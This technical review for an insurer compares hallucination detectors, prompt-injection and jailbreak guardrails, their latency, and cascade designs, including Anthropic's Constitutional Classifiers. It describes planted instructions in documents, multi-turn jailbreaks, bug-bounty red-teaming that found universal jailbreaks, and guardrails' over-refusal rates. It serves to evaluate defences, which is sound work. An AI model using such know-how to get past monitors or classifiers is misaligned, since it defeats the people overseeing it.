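Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to detect hallucinations and tested it on several benchmarks. Its F1 score was 0.996 on HaluEval, but only 0.671 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.663 on TRIVIA+.

HaluEval prompted GPT-3.5 to write wrong answers, and these differ from unintentional errors in ways that a detector can learn. When Chen and colleagues plotted numerical representations of the texts, HaluEval's hallucinations were separate from its correct answers, while those in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ were mixed in with the correct ones. HaluEval's source texts are also much shorter, but that explains little of the gap, because the detector's F1 was still only 0.725 on TRIVIA+ answers with sources under 1,000 characters.

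A vendor's near-perfect score on HaluEval is therefore weak evidence that its checker works well. The same caution applies to *From Detection to Diagnosis* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model to locate, explain and correct hallucinations as well as detect them. These abilities would be very useful to a claims handler, but the paper's claim to beat earlier detectors is based on HaluEval, and many of its training errors were artificial, such as a red rose changed to a pink one.

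F1 hides how the detectors fail on natural hallucinations. False-positive rates can be worked out from the precision, catch rate and accuracy that Chen and colleagues report:

| Detector | RAGTruth questions: unfaithful answers caught | Faithful answers flagged | TRIVIA+: unfaithful answers caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 86% | 21% | 82% | 29% |
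| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 70% | 9% | 77% | 30% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 73% | 73% | 23% |

SelfCheckGPT generates several answers to the same question and checks whether they disagree. On RAGTruth it flagged nearly three-quarters of the good answers, which rules it out as a guardrail at that setting.

An insurer checking 10,000 answers a day, 930 of them unsupported, would wrongly flag about 2,600 supported answers at the judge's TRIVIA+ rates. Moving a threshold could reduce that number but would also let more hallucinations through. Rewriting the prompt can also involve a tradeoff. A commercial prompt-improvement tool raised the catch rate of one version of the judge from 88% to 96% on RAGTruth but lowered its precision from 49% to 37%.

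Every detector did worse on sources longer than 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. The judge's F1 fell from 0.722 on medium-length sources to 0.621, and the fine-tuned detector's fell from 0.702 to 0.504. Most insurance policies are far longer than 800 words, so it is probably better to retrieve the few relevant clauses than to give the checker the whole document.

Chen and colleagues also show that a test can mislead when a language model writes the labels. A judge with three worked examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.929 against labels from a language model, but 0.692 against human labels. The model's labels appear to come from the same judge without the examples, so the two versions probably shared many mistakes. Buyers should ask who labelled a vendor's test data. They should also treat Li and colleagues' figures with some caution, because GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers in that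 benchmark.

Anyone who trains a detector in-house has to check that it works. Mulakkayala and colleagues trained detectors of two sizes, five times each, and one run at each size failed. One of the failed detectors returned empty text for every example they inspected, which software that doesn't check for empty output could treat as a finding of no hallucinations.

### How good are LLM judges?

Chen and colleagues found that a simple judge is competitive with trained detectors, but Rathmayr and colleagues found that judges do far worse than probes. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked four observer models directly whether an answer contained anything unsupported, the AUROCs ranged from 0.418 to 0.728. Probes on the same models' activations scored 0.879 to 0.894, so the models' internal states contained information that their verdicts did not reflect.

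The two studies used very different judges, so their findings are less contradictory than they look. Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024, with a carefully developed prompt. Rathmayr and colleagues used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and a single prompt not tuned for any of them. Llama 3.1 8B scored below chance, which suggests a problem with the prompt, and Rathmayr and colleagues concede that better prompting could raise all four results.

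Larger judges also seem to do better. In the Qwen family, the AUROC rose from 0.661 for the smallest judge to 0.728 for the largest. *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (Abbes, Prato and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on a related task, deciding whether a document contains the answer to a question. On one dataset, with no training for the task, a 1-billion-parameter Llama was right 55% of the time, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 82% and GPT-4o 95.5%.

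But a larger model may still flag too many clean answers to be useful as a guardrail. Mulakkayala and colleagues gave three larger open-weight judges 176 answers in which RAGTruth's annotators had found no hallucinations. Qwen2.5 32B passed 26% of them, Llama 3.1 70B 22% and Gemma 2 27B 2%. These answers were unusually difficult, since another detector had already flagged all of them, and some may contain errors that the annotators missed.

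Neither study makes the comparison a buyer would most want, because Chen and colleagues did not test LettuceDetect or an observer probe, and Rathmayr and colleagues did not test a large commercial judge. Their F1 scores on RAGTruth are not comparable, because Chen and colleagues used only its question-answering examples, where hallucinations are rarer. Current models are much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and may well make better judges. An insurer should test one on a few hundred of its own answers before deciding whether to use a judge, and should not assume that a cheap small model will judge as well as an expensive large one.

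### Errors that a groundedness check passes

A perfect groundedness checker would still pass some dangerously wrong answers, because it treats the sources as the truth.

The source itself may be wrong, as when the assistant retrieves last year's edition of the policy. Retrieving both editions does not solve the problem, because Bedrock combines all the sources in a request before it checks the answer. A statement that matches the old edition may count as supported even if the new one contradicts it. Planted text is worse. If a dishonest builder writes in a report that the pipe burst suddenly, and the assistant repeats it, the groundedness checker passes the answer because it matches the report. Only an injection detector, a comparison with other records or a suspicious handler might catch the lie.

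A checker can also pass a false answer when a relevant document is missing. Suppose a home insurance policy covers burst pipes, but a separate endorsement excludes homes left empty for more than 30 days. If the assistant retrieves only the main policy, the retrieved text fully supports "The policy covers the burst pipe", even though the claim is false for a customer whose home was empty for longer than that.

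Abbes and colleagues partly address this problem with a small encoder that checks whether the retrieved document contains enough information before the assistant answers. Their best encoders were right about 90% of the time on two sets of ordinary questions and 76% of the time on questions about COVID-19 research, where GPT-4o did no better. This check should help when retrieval returns a useless document, but it would probably miss the endorsement because the main policy appears to answer the question. Abbes and colleagues tested only single documents and acknowledge that their method does not detect contradictions within the retrieved text.

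Finally, an answer can mislead even when every sentence in it is supported. "The policy pays for damage from burst pipes" is accurate, but a customer who isn't told about the £500 excess may expect the full £3,200. A check for unsupported additions is not designed to flag omissions. Bedrock's relevance score does not help much, because one relevant passage is enough for the whole answer to count as relevant.

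For facts that decide a payment, the insurer does better to have ordinary code look up the excess, the policy edition and any endorsements in the customer's record and show them to the handler, whatever the assistant wrote. Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks, which AWS sells separately from the grounding check, similarly test an answer against a set of rules. They too depend on somebody keeping the rules up to date.

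### What to do with a flagged answer

The simplest response is to withhold the answer. This makes sense where no answer is better than a wrong one, as with a drug dose, but it would infuriate the insurer's staff. If the checker wrongly flags 29% of good answers, handlers will soon go back to searching the policy themselves or try to turn the checker off.

Regenerating makes the user wait a little but keeps the conversation going. If first and second attempts failed independently, one retry at the rates of the insurer's hypothetical checker would cut flagged answers from 1,651 to about 270 and let through about 30 more unsupported ones. Often the failures won't be independent. When the retrieved text doesn't contain the answer, another attempt gives the model another chance to invent one, and repeated attempts select for inventions that the checker misses. Searching the documents again would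 be a better second step.

Mulakkayala and colleagues tested ways to remove or correct unsupported claims in August 2026. They took 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged, split them into 7,926 claims and scored each claim with the formula above. If a claim scored below 0.5, they deleted it, replaced it with the closest passage from the source, or had a language model rewrite it. If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the software fell back on a simpler repair, with deletion as the last resort.

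In one example, an answer stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source mentioned only the possible prison term. Deletion removed the whole statement. Rewriting worked better because it kept the supported part, "She could face 15 years in prison". It worked badly in another case, where the software replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambience with a line from the source about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming".

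Three language models then judged the repaired answers:

| | Delete | Replace | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 62% | 72% | 79% |
| Fall in answers judged to contain hallucinations, Qwen2.5 32B | 39 points | 32 points | 28 points |
| The same, Llama 3.1 70B | 26 points | 22 points | 21 points |
| The same, Gemma 2 27B | 4 points | 3 points | 2 points |

Deletion removed the most hallucinations but also the most text, leaving 64% of the original compared with 80% after rewriting. All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but their estimates of the size of the effect differed too much for any single figure to be very reliable. Even by Qwen's estimate, the most favourable of the three, about 54% of the answers still contained something unsupported after deletion.

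The repairs also damaged good material. The model that scored the claims caught 86% of the unsupported ones, but its precision was only 40%, so three out of five claims it sent for repair were fine according to the human annotations. The software edited 83.5% of the answers the annotators had found clean, though some of those edits may have removed errors the annotators missed. Nobody checked whether the repaired answers were still useful, and Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that a system can improve its hallucination score just by deleting more.

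In insurance, a wrong deletion can be worse than the original fault. Take the answer "The policy covers burst pipes. It does not cover homes left empty for more than 30 days." If the software wrongly deletes the second sentence, the first is still fully supported but could lead the insurer to pay a claim it does not owe. Microsoft's optional correction feature carries a similar risk because Microsoft says it rewrites flagged content in real time. An insurer that uses automatic repair should at least keep the original answer and show the handler what changed.

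The remaining option is to refer the answer to a person, which adds little work here because the claims handler is already reading it. The assistant can show the full answer with "It also pays for a hotel during the repairs" highlighted and the retrieved policy clauses beside it. The handler can then see in a few seconds that the clauses do not mention hotels, and check the rest of the policy before promising the customer a hotel. This needs a checker that marks words or claims, such as LettuceDetect or an entailment check. A probe can still help decide which answers to highlight, but a probability of 0.7 alone does not show the handler which claim to check.

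## What fits into 20 milliseconds?

A small classifier on a graphics card can check a few hundred words in 20 milliseconds (ms) if it runs close to the application and requests don't queue. An 8-billion-parameter guard model normally takes longer, as does a check that writes out its reasons. Published speeds vary so much that it is hard to tell which products are fast enough. For example, two sources give 4 ms and 92.4 ms for the same detector on the same type of graphics card.

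### When 20 ms matters

Voice assistants have the tightest limits. People in conversation usually answer each other within about 200 ms, and to sound natural, a voice assistant has to recognise the speech, produce a reply and start talking in not much more than that. A 20 ms check uses a tenth of those 200 ms, while a 150 ms check uses three-quarters.

Live chat leaves more time for checks. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) puts a language model's response time at 300 to 2,000 ms, so a 20 ms check adds between 1% and 7%. Many developers aim for 100 ms instead. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) treats that as the limit for real-time use. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents, with a target of finishing 90% of requests within 100 ms (the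 p90). The guardrail checks both the request and the response, so customers wait for it twice.

The delay adds up when an agent makes many tool calls. If the insurer's assistant needs 30 calls to settle a complicated claim, and a guardrail checks every call and every result, the 60 checks add 1.2 seconds at 20 ms each, or 6 seconds at 100 ms. The model also has to run about 30 times, which takes between 9 seconds and a minute. The 100 ms checks would add about 10% to that time with the slowest model and two-thirds with the fastest.

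A check that runs on every token has to be faster still. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a safeguard that monitors an answer while the model generates it. This takes about 2.3 ms per token, or about 2.4 seconds for an answer of 1,024 tokens.

For the insurer's claims assistant, 20 ms is an arbitrary target. A handler who waits a second or two for an answer, and then spends longer reading it, won't notice another 100 ms. A payment to a builder could wait a minute. Insisting on 20 ms would rule out the larger detectors without any benefit.

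### Where the time goes

The delay from one check has up to five parts:

total time = network + queue + tokenisation + model + written verdict

Network time is the trip to the guardrail and back, which is short within one data centre but can take tens of milliseconds to another region. Pal and colleagues found that models accessed through OpenAI's and Anthropic's services could not consistently meet Uber's 100 ms limit, so Uber runs an open-weight model on its own servers. Queueing time is the wait while the server handles earlier requests. Tokenisation, which splits the text into tokens, usually takes a millisecond or so for a short text. The model then processes the tokens, and a generative guard may then write an explanation.

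Published timings often leave out part of the delay. The figures for ADTGuard exclude tokenisation, data transfer and the network. Reflex-Guard's headline time of 37.6 ms is the sum of the component times in its fastest version. Full requests to that version took 54.9 ms on average. The paper's summary pairs the 37.6 ms with a catch rate of 95.9%, but that rate comes from a slower version that averaged 69.8 ms.

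A time "per input" can mislead too. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, timed an 8-billion-parameter guard on an H100, a newer card than the A100. The guard took 70 ms to give a verdict on one prompt, and 25 ms per prompt in batches of 50. The second figure is the time for the whole batch divided by 50, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 25 ms even though each user in the batch waits about 1.2 seconds.

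### How much computing a check needs

A language model uses nearly every parameter once for each token, in one multiplication and one addition. For short texts, this gives a good estimate of the work:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

An A100's peak speed is about 312 trillion operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision, and half of that is a reasonable assumption for well-written software. Ordinary processors vary widely, but one trillion operations a second is a convenient round figure for a server without a graphics card. For 512 tokens, the estimates are:

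| Model | Operations | A100 at half its peak speed | Server without a graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 22 million parameters | 0.02 trillion | 0.1 ms | 23 ms |
| Encoder, 86 million | 0.09 trillion | 0.6 ms | 88 ms |
| Guard model, 0.6 billion | 0.6 trillion | 4 ms | 0.6 s |
| Guard model, 3 billion | 3 trillion | 20 ms | 3 s |
| Guard model, 8 billion | 8 trillion | 52 ms | 8 s |

A guard model of 3 billion parameters would therefore use the entire 20 ms, leaving no time for network delay or queueing. On a server without a graphics card, even the 86-million-parameter encoder is too slow to check 512 tokens within that limit, though it could check a 100-token question in about 17 ms.

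Small models rarely get close to these estimates on a graphics card, because starting each step of the calculation takes longer than the step itself. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that its detector took 19 ms on both an A100 and a T4, an older card with about a fifth of the A100's peak speed. If the arithmetic had been the bottleneck, the T4 would have been much slower. A buyer with a small detector may therefore gain more from better software than from an expensive card.

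The number of parameters can also be a misleading guide to speed, because some models use only a fraction of them for each token. Uber's guard has about 30 billion but uses 3 billion per token. In Pal and colleagues' comparison, its median time was 95 ms, against 168 ms and 170 ms for ordinary models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model was faster, at 81 ms, but it approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, while Uber's guard approved at least 99%.

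**Written verdicts.** To write a token, the graphics card has to read all the model's parameters from memory. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An A100 reads about 2,000 gigabytes a second, so each token takes about 8 ms. A one-token verdict adds almost no time, because the model produces its first token as soon as it has processed the input. A 50-token explanation adds about 400 ms.

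Islam and colleagues' measurements fit this estimate. Their guard took 70 ms to give a verdict alone and 505 ms when it also wrote a short record with a label and the suspicious phrases. The model they trained it to imitate, which writes out its reasoning first, took more than 9 seconds. An insurer that wants a reason for every flag could have the guard give its verdict first and then explain only the prompts it flags.

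**Long documents.** Suppose a builder's repair report has ten pages and 5,120 tokens. An encoder that accepts 512 tokens at a time has to check it in ten windows, which should take at least 6 ms on an A100 and nearly 0.9 seconds without a graphics card. An instruction split between two windows might escape detection, so the insurer may want each window to overlap half of the previous one. That makes 19 windows and nearly doubles both times, to 11 ms and 1.7 seconds. An 8-billion-parameter guard would need at least half a second for the same report, even on the A100.

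### What happens on a busy server

Most published speeds come from a server that handles one request at a time. In live use, requests arrive at random and some have to wait. The simplest standard model of a queue has one server and check times that vary randomly around an average:

average time = average check time ÷ (1 − load)

The load is the share of time the server is busy. If a check takes 8 ms on average and the load is 80%, or 100 requests a second, the average rises to 8 ÷ 0.2 = 40 ms. One request in a hundred takes more than 184 ms. To keep the average at 20 ms, the insurer would have to limit the load to 60%, or 75 requests a second.

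More consistent check times reduce the average delay. If every check took exactly 8 ms, the average at 80% load would be 24 ms instead of 40 ms. One very long document can hold up dozens of short questions behind it, so it makes sense to send documents to a separate server.

Median latency can miss the delay that a queue adds to the slowest requests. When Pal and colleagues varied the traffic to Uber's guardrail from 5 to 50 requests a second, the median stayed between 19 and 25 ms and the p90 between 57 and 61 ms, but the p99 rose from 77 to 104 ms. These medians are much lower than the 95 ms in the comparison of models. One likely reason is that about 93% of each input was the same opening text, which a server can process once and reuse. A guard that has to process a new repair report each time wouldn't have that advantage.

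Slow checks matter more when there are several of them. If a request goes through three checks in a row, each late 1% of the time, and the delays are independent, then 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of requests will be delayed at least once. For the agent with 60 checks, about 45% of tasks will be. Running checks in parallel shortens the total time, but the request still has to wait for the slowest one.

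Some requests can also be slow even when the server has no queue. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested AdvGuard, which looks for patterns across several requests, on 1,000 consecutive 512-token queries. AdvGuard averaged 33 ms, but its p99 was 99 ms. In Ahmed and colleagues' test of Reflex-Guard, every version had a p99 of at least 285 ms. They used only 100 prompts, so each p99 depends on the slowest one or two, and a reliable p99 needs thousands of requests.

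A buyer also can't find a chain's p95 latency by adding up the p95s of its components. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* gives a median of 61.2 ms and a p95 of 97.4 ms for a chain of six checks on an A100. That p95 is the sum of the six components' p95s, which would be correct only if they were all slow on the same requests. If they slowed down independently, the chain's p95 would be closer to 78 ms. The insurer should therefore time the whole chain.

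### The fastest detectors and what they catch

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, compared fifteen guard models, including their own 0.6-billion-parameter model of that name. They sent benchmark prompts of various lengths, one at a time, so the times below include no queue. The last column covers 4,417 English injections:

| Guard model | Parameters | Median time | Injections caught |
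|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 14.3 ms | 88% |
| Shieldstral 1.0 | 3 billion | 14.7 ms | 74% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 0.6 billion | 16.9 ms | 87% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 20.5 ms | 68% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 billion | 37.2 ms | 73% |
| SingGuard | 2 billion | 53.4 ms | 76% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 8 billion | 71.8 ms | 90% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 152.7 ms | 83% |
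| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard | 8 billion | 243.3 ms | 85% |

Three of the fifteen guardrails had a median latency below 20 ms. Size explains only part of the difference in speed. The 3-billion-parameter Shieldstral was more than twice as fast as the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, probably because the two models generate different amounts of text and the server runs them differently. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, for example, generates a single token.

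Larger models did not reliably catch more injections. The 8-billion-parameter YuFeng model caught only three percentage points more than the small one, with more than four times the delay. But the only two models that scored higher overall than HiveTraceGuard-Pro across nineteen groups of tests were slower, at 53.4 and 71.8 ms.

The 88% needs some caution because the English injections are translations of a Russian set, and at least 27% of that set overlaps with HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data. The set also contains no harmless prompts. Across all the tests, HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 26.8% of harmless texts, which is far too many for automatic blocking. Some of the harmless texts were deliberately difficult, though, and it flagged only 1.6% of undisguised harmless Russian requests in a test that its developers wrote.

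Even in the fast run, the p95 was 28.8 ms, so more than one request in twenty took longer than 20 ms. The speed also depends on the set-up. When Oblakov and colleagues ran the same model on an A100 with different server settings, the median rose to 32.8 ms and the p99 to 76 ms. A buyer who downloads the model could easily get the slower result.

The two reported speeds for Prompt Guard 2 are very different. Meta's documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, gives 92.4 ms for 512 tokens on an A100, while Albrethsen and colleagues report 4 ms on an A100 without stating the input length. The estimate of 0.6 ms for the arithmetic suggests that Meta's figure is mostly overhead, so 4 ms is plausible for efficient software and short messages. Meta also offers a 22-million-parameter version, which took 19.3 ms for 512 tokens. In Meta's own tests, the small version caught 88.7% of English jailbreaks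 at an FPR of 1%, and the larger one caught 97.5%. The larger model did much worse in Shire and Kim's tests.

Albrethsen and colleagues' detector, DeepContext, keeps a running memory of the conversation, so it can catch a jailbreak that an attacker spreads over several messages. It caught 83% of 210 such attacks, compared with 60% for Prompt Guard 2, and wrongly flagged about 3.5% of harmless conversations (inferred from its precision). It took 19 ms, just within the 20 ms limit, but 474 ms on a free cloud server without a graphics card.

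The speeds they give for competing products are less reliable. They list IBM's Granite Guardian at 125 ms in a table and 1,430 ms in the text. They list Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version at 64 ms, less than half of Oblakov and colleagues' figure. Of the three cloud services they tested, Microsoft's took 77 ms, Google's 81 ms and AWS's 235 ms, including network time. A customer in the same data centre as the service might get a faster answer.

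Reflex-Guard shows how overhead can use up the 20 ms limit. It converts each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, and passes them to a simple classifier. On a T4 GPU, the embedding alone took 35.3 ms, although the arithmetic should take only about a millisecond even for 512 tokens. Better software might therefore bring it under 20 ms, but faster software would not help it catch more attacks. At the default threshold, it caught none of 60 jailbreaks that hid a harmful request inside a harmless-looking structure.

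*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) needs no graphics card because it combines three small neural networks of an older type. It takes about 50 ms on a desktop processor, for inputs of unstated length. Neves and colleagues report an F1 of 0.92, but on only 50 prompts, which they also used to choose the threshold. On 200 prompts from a separate benchmark, GuardNet caught 85% of the harmful ones and flagged 53% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would interrupt more than half of the insurer's honest requests.

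*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested much simpler word-frequency classifiers. The fastest met the 20 ms limit, taking 3.4 ms on a 32-core server without a graphics card. It caught 95.5% of jailbreaks from the sources in its training data but only 27% of attacks from other sources. Two small neural networks caught more of these unfamiliar attacks but exceeded the limit even with a graphics card. A DeBERTa encoder took 27.5 ms on an A100 and caught 48%. Mamba took 24.3 ms with the graphics card and 1.7 seconds without it. It caught 97.5% but also flagged about 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in the test, which is a small sample.

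### Which types of check qualify

| Type of check | Measured by | Time | Hardware and input | Within 20 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* | 2.1 ms | Server with an A100; ordinary questions | Yes |
| Word-frequency classifier | Majhi and colleagues | 3.4 ms | 32-core processor; benchmark prompts | Yes |
| Encoder, 22 million parameters | Meta | 19.3 ms | A100; 512 tokens | Only just |
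| Encoder, 86 million parameters | Albrethsen and colleagues; Meta | 4 ms; 92.4 ms | A100; length not stated; 512 tokens | Depends on software and length |
| Small neural networks, no graphics card | Neves and colleagues; Albrethsen and colleagues | 50 ms; 474 ms | Desktop processor; free cloud server; lengths not stated | No |
| Guard model, 0.6 billion, one-token verdict | Oblakov and colleagues | 14.3 ms; 32.8 ms | Two server set-ups; benchmark prompts | At the median, in one set-up |
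| Guard model, 8 billion, bare verdict | Islam and colleagues | 70 ms | H100; benchmark prompts | No |
| Guard model, 8 billion, with written record | Islam and colleagues | 505 ms | H100; benchmark prompts | No |
| Cloud service | Albrethsen and colleagues | 77 to 235 ms | Includes the network | No |

An activation probe that reuses the assistant's own activations adds only a few thousand multiplications, which should take well under a millisecond. If the probe needs a separate model, it takes as long as that model takes to run.

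No groundedness checker in Rathmayr and colleagues' comparison met 20 ms, and many insurance policies are longer than any text in that test.

Someone may well build a faster groundedness checker, one that takes 20 ms on documents as long as the sources in the TRIVIA+ benchmark. Those sources average around 2,300 tokens, which an encoder with 150 million parameters would process in about 4 ms on an A100 at half its peak speed. A vendor that claims to have such a checker should state the lengths of both the source and the answer, and the insurer should time it on its own longest policy.

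## Can slower checks be used without making users wait?

A check that takes far longer than 20 ms need not hold up most users if it runs on only a few requests, or runs while something else is happening. There are four common arrangements, which differ in what can go wrong before the slow check reaches its verdict:

| Arrangement | What the user waits for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade: a cheap check on everything, then a costlier one on what it flags | The cheap check, and occasionally both | The costlier check never runs on attacks that the cheap one misses |
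| Parallel check: runs while the model works | Whichever takes longer | The model may already have called a tool |
| Streaming check: runs on the answer piece by piece | A short stretch of held-back text, or nothing | The user may read part of a bad answer |
| Asynchronous check: runs after delivery | Nothing | The user may act on the whole answer |

### How to calculate a cascade's performance

Suppose the insurer's first check takes 10 ms, catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless requests. Everything it flags goes to a second check, which takes 300 ms, catches 90% of the attacks that reach it and clears 98% of the harmless requests. (These figures are invented.) An attack has to fail both checks to be caught, and a harmless request has to fail both to cause a false alarm, so the rates multiply:

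catch rate = 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%

FPR = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%

mean time = first check + share escalated × second check = 10 + 0.05 × 300 = 25 ms

About 5% of requests are escalated, and attacks are too rare to change that share. Escalated requests take 310 ms and the rest take 10 ms. With a million requests a day and 100 attacks, the first check alone would catch 90 attacks and raise about 50,000 false alarms, while the cascade would catch 81 attacks and raise 1,000 false alarms.

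That 81% is just short of the 82% the insurer needs, and even a perfect second check could raise it only to 90%, because the first check misses the other 10% of attacks. Setting the first check's threshold low usually makes sense, so that fewer attacks get past it. If the first check caught 98% of attacks and flagged 15% of harmless requests, and the second performed as before, the cascade would catch 88% of attacks at an FPR of 0.3%, with a mean latency of 55 ms.

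The second check's rates have to be measured on requests that the first check has flagged. A vendor's FPR on ordinary traffic can't be used for this, because the harmless requests that reach the second check are the ones that look like attacks. ProtectAI's detector flagged 22% of Shire and Kim's hard harmless prompts. If the second check flagged the same share of the harmless requests it received, the cascade's FPR would be 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

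Agents often trigger the slower second check. A task with 60 checks has a 95% chance of escalating at least once, although the checks would add only 1.5 seconds on average, compared with 18 seconds if the second check ran every time. The second stage also needs spare capacity. At 100 requests a second, it receives 1.5 seconds of work every second, which two servers can handle. If an attacker sends enough suspicious requests to raise the escalated share to 20%, the work rises to 6 seconds every second, and the queue grows until somebody adds servers.

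### Gate AI: 60 ms or 571 ms?

Goehausen and Sousa (2026) report timings in *Gate AI* for their own cascade, which detects prompt injections and jailbreaks. About 90% of requests stop after the first stage. The median latency is 53 ms and the p90 is 60 ms, but the p95 is 571 ms and the p99 is 612 ms. The mean of 104 ms is close to what the formula gives, which is 53 ms plus a tenth of the roughly 520 ms that the second stage adds.

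A vendor could truthfully advertise such a product as taking 60 ms or 571 ms, depending on which percentile it quotes. A buyer learns more from knowing how long each stage takes and what share of its own traffic needs the second stage. If a fifth of the insurer's requests went to the second stage, the mean time would be about 157 ms.

The product's makers ran this test themselves, on warmed-up machines without bursts of traffic. They also timed the stages separately and combined the results, so a live system may well be slower. The catch rate was 95.4% at an FPR of 1.0%, on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks. The training and test data both included samples from every source, as in the easier of Fomin's two tests. Results also varied by source, and the F1 was only 80% on BIPIA, whose planted instructions are the closest in the set to a doctored repair report.

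### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published two generations of a guardrail against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used language models to generate training examples from it. They then trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. Attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break a prototype, and none got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

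A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, it blocked 95% of jailbreaks, compared with 14% for Claude alone. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so they are weak evidence about this more usable version. Anthropic has since said that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden questions in a subject.

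Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, developed the second generation in stages. They first replaced the two classifiers with a single one that checks the answer together with the prompt, because an answer can look harmless without its prompt. This made the system harder to break but increased compute by half. They then put a smaller classifier in front of a newer version of the main one, to which it escalated about 10% of traffic. The smaller classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange, but it ran on every exchange, so it accounted for 77% of the two classifiers' combined compute.

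The final system therefore uses an activation probe as its first stage. The probe reads activations that Claude computes anyway, at every token of every exchange. On an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The system's probe averages its scores over recent tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it.

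The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. If running the main classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the earlier cascade took about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The new one takes about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

For escalated exchanges, the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

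These are scores before conversion into probabilities, like the total s in the word-frequency detector. Suppose the probe gives 2 (a probability of 88%) and the classifier gives −1 (27%). The final weighted score is 0.65 (66%). With a threshold of 50%, the classifier in a simple cascade would have cleared this exchange, but the weighted score flags it. Combining the scores works because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. LettuceDetect and the observer probe also made different mistakes, and averaging their groundedness scores beat routing.

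Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
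| Separate prompt and answer classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then main classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and main classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and convincing. Anthropic puts the final system's cost at roughly 1% on top of running Claude Opus 4.

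The improvement in security is less certain. If the system were no more secure than the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. About 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system produced no universal jailbreak. But the bounty's participants also found no universal jailbreak in the earlier cascade that matched an unguarded model's detail on every question, and experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in that cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

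The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of shadow mode on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. Anthropic calls it an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. But in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of requests, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate systems also refused less than the final one. Still, 0.05% is very low, equivalent to 500 refusals in a million requests.

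An insurer can't adopt this system as is, because it targets jailbreaks about weapons, not injections, and a company renting Claude can't read the activations the probe needs. With an open-weight model, the insurer could run an injection probe such as PIShield before a slower detector, but it would have to measure the catch rate itself.

### Checking the prompt while the model works

If a check takes 300 ms and the model takes 2 seconds to answer, running both at once means the user waits 2 seconds instead of 2.3. When the check blocks a request, the computation used for the answer is wasted, but little is wasted overall if blocking is rare.

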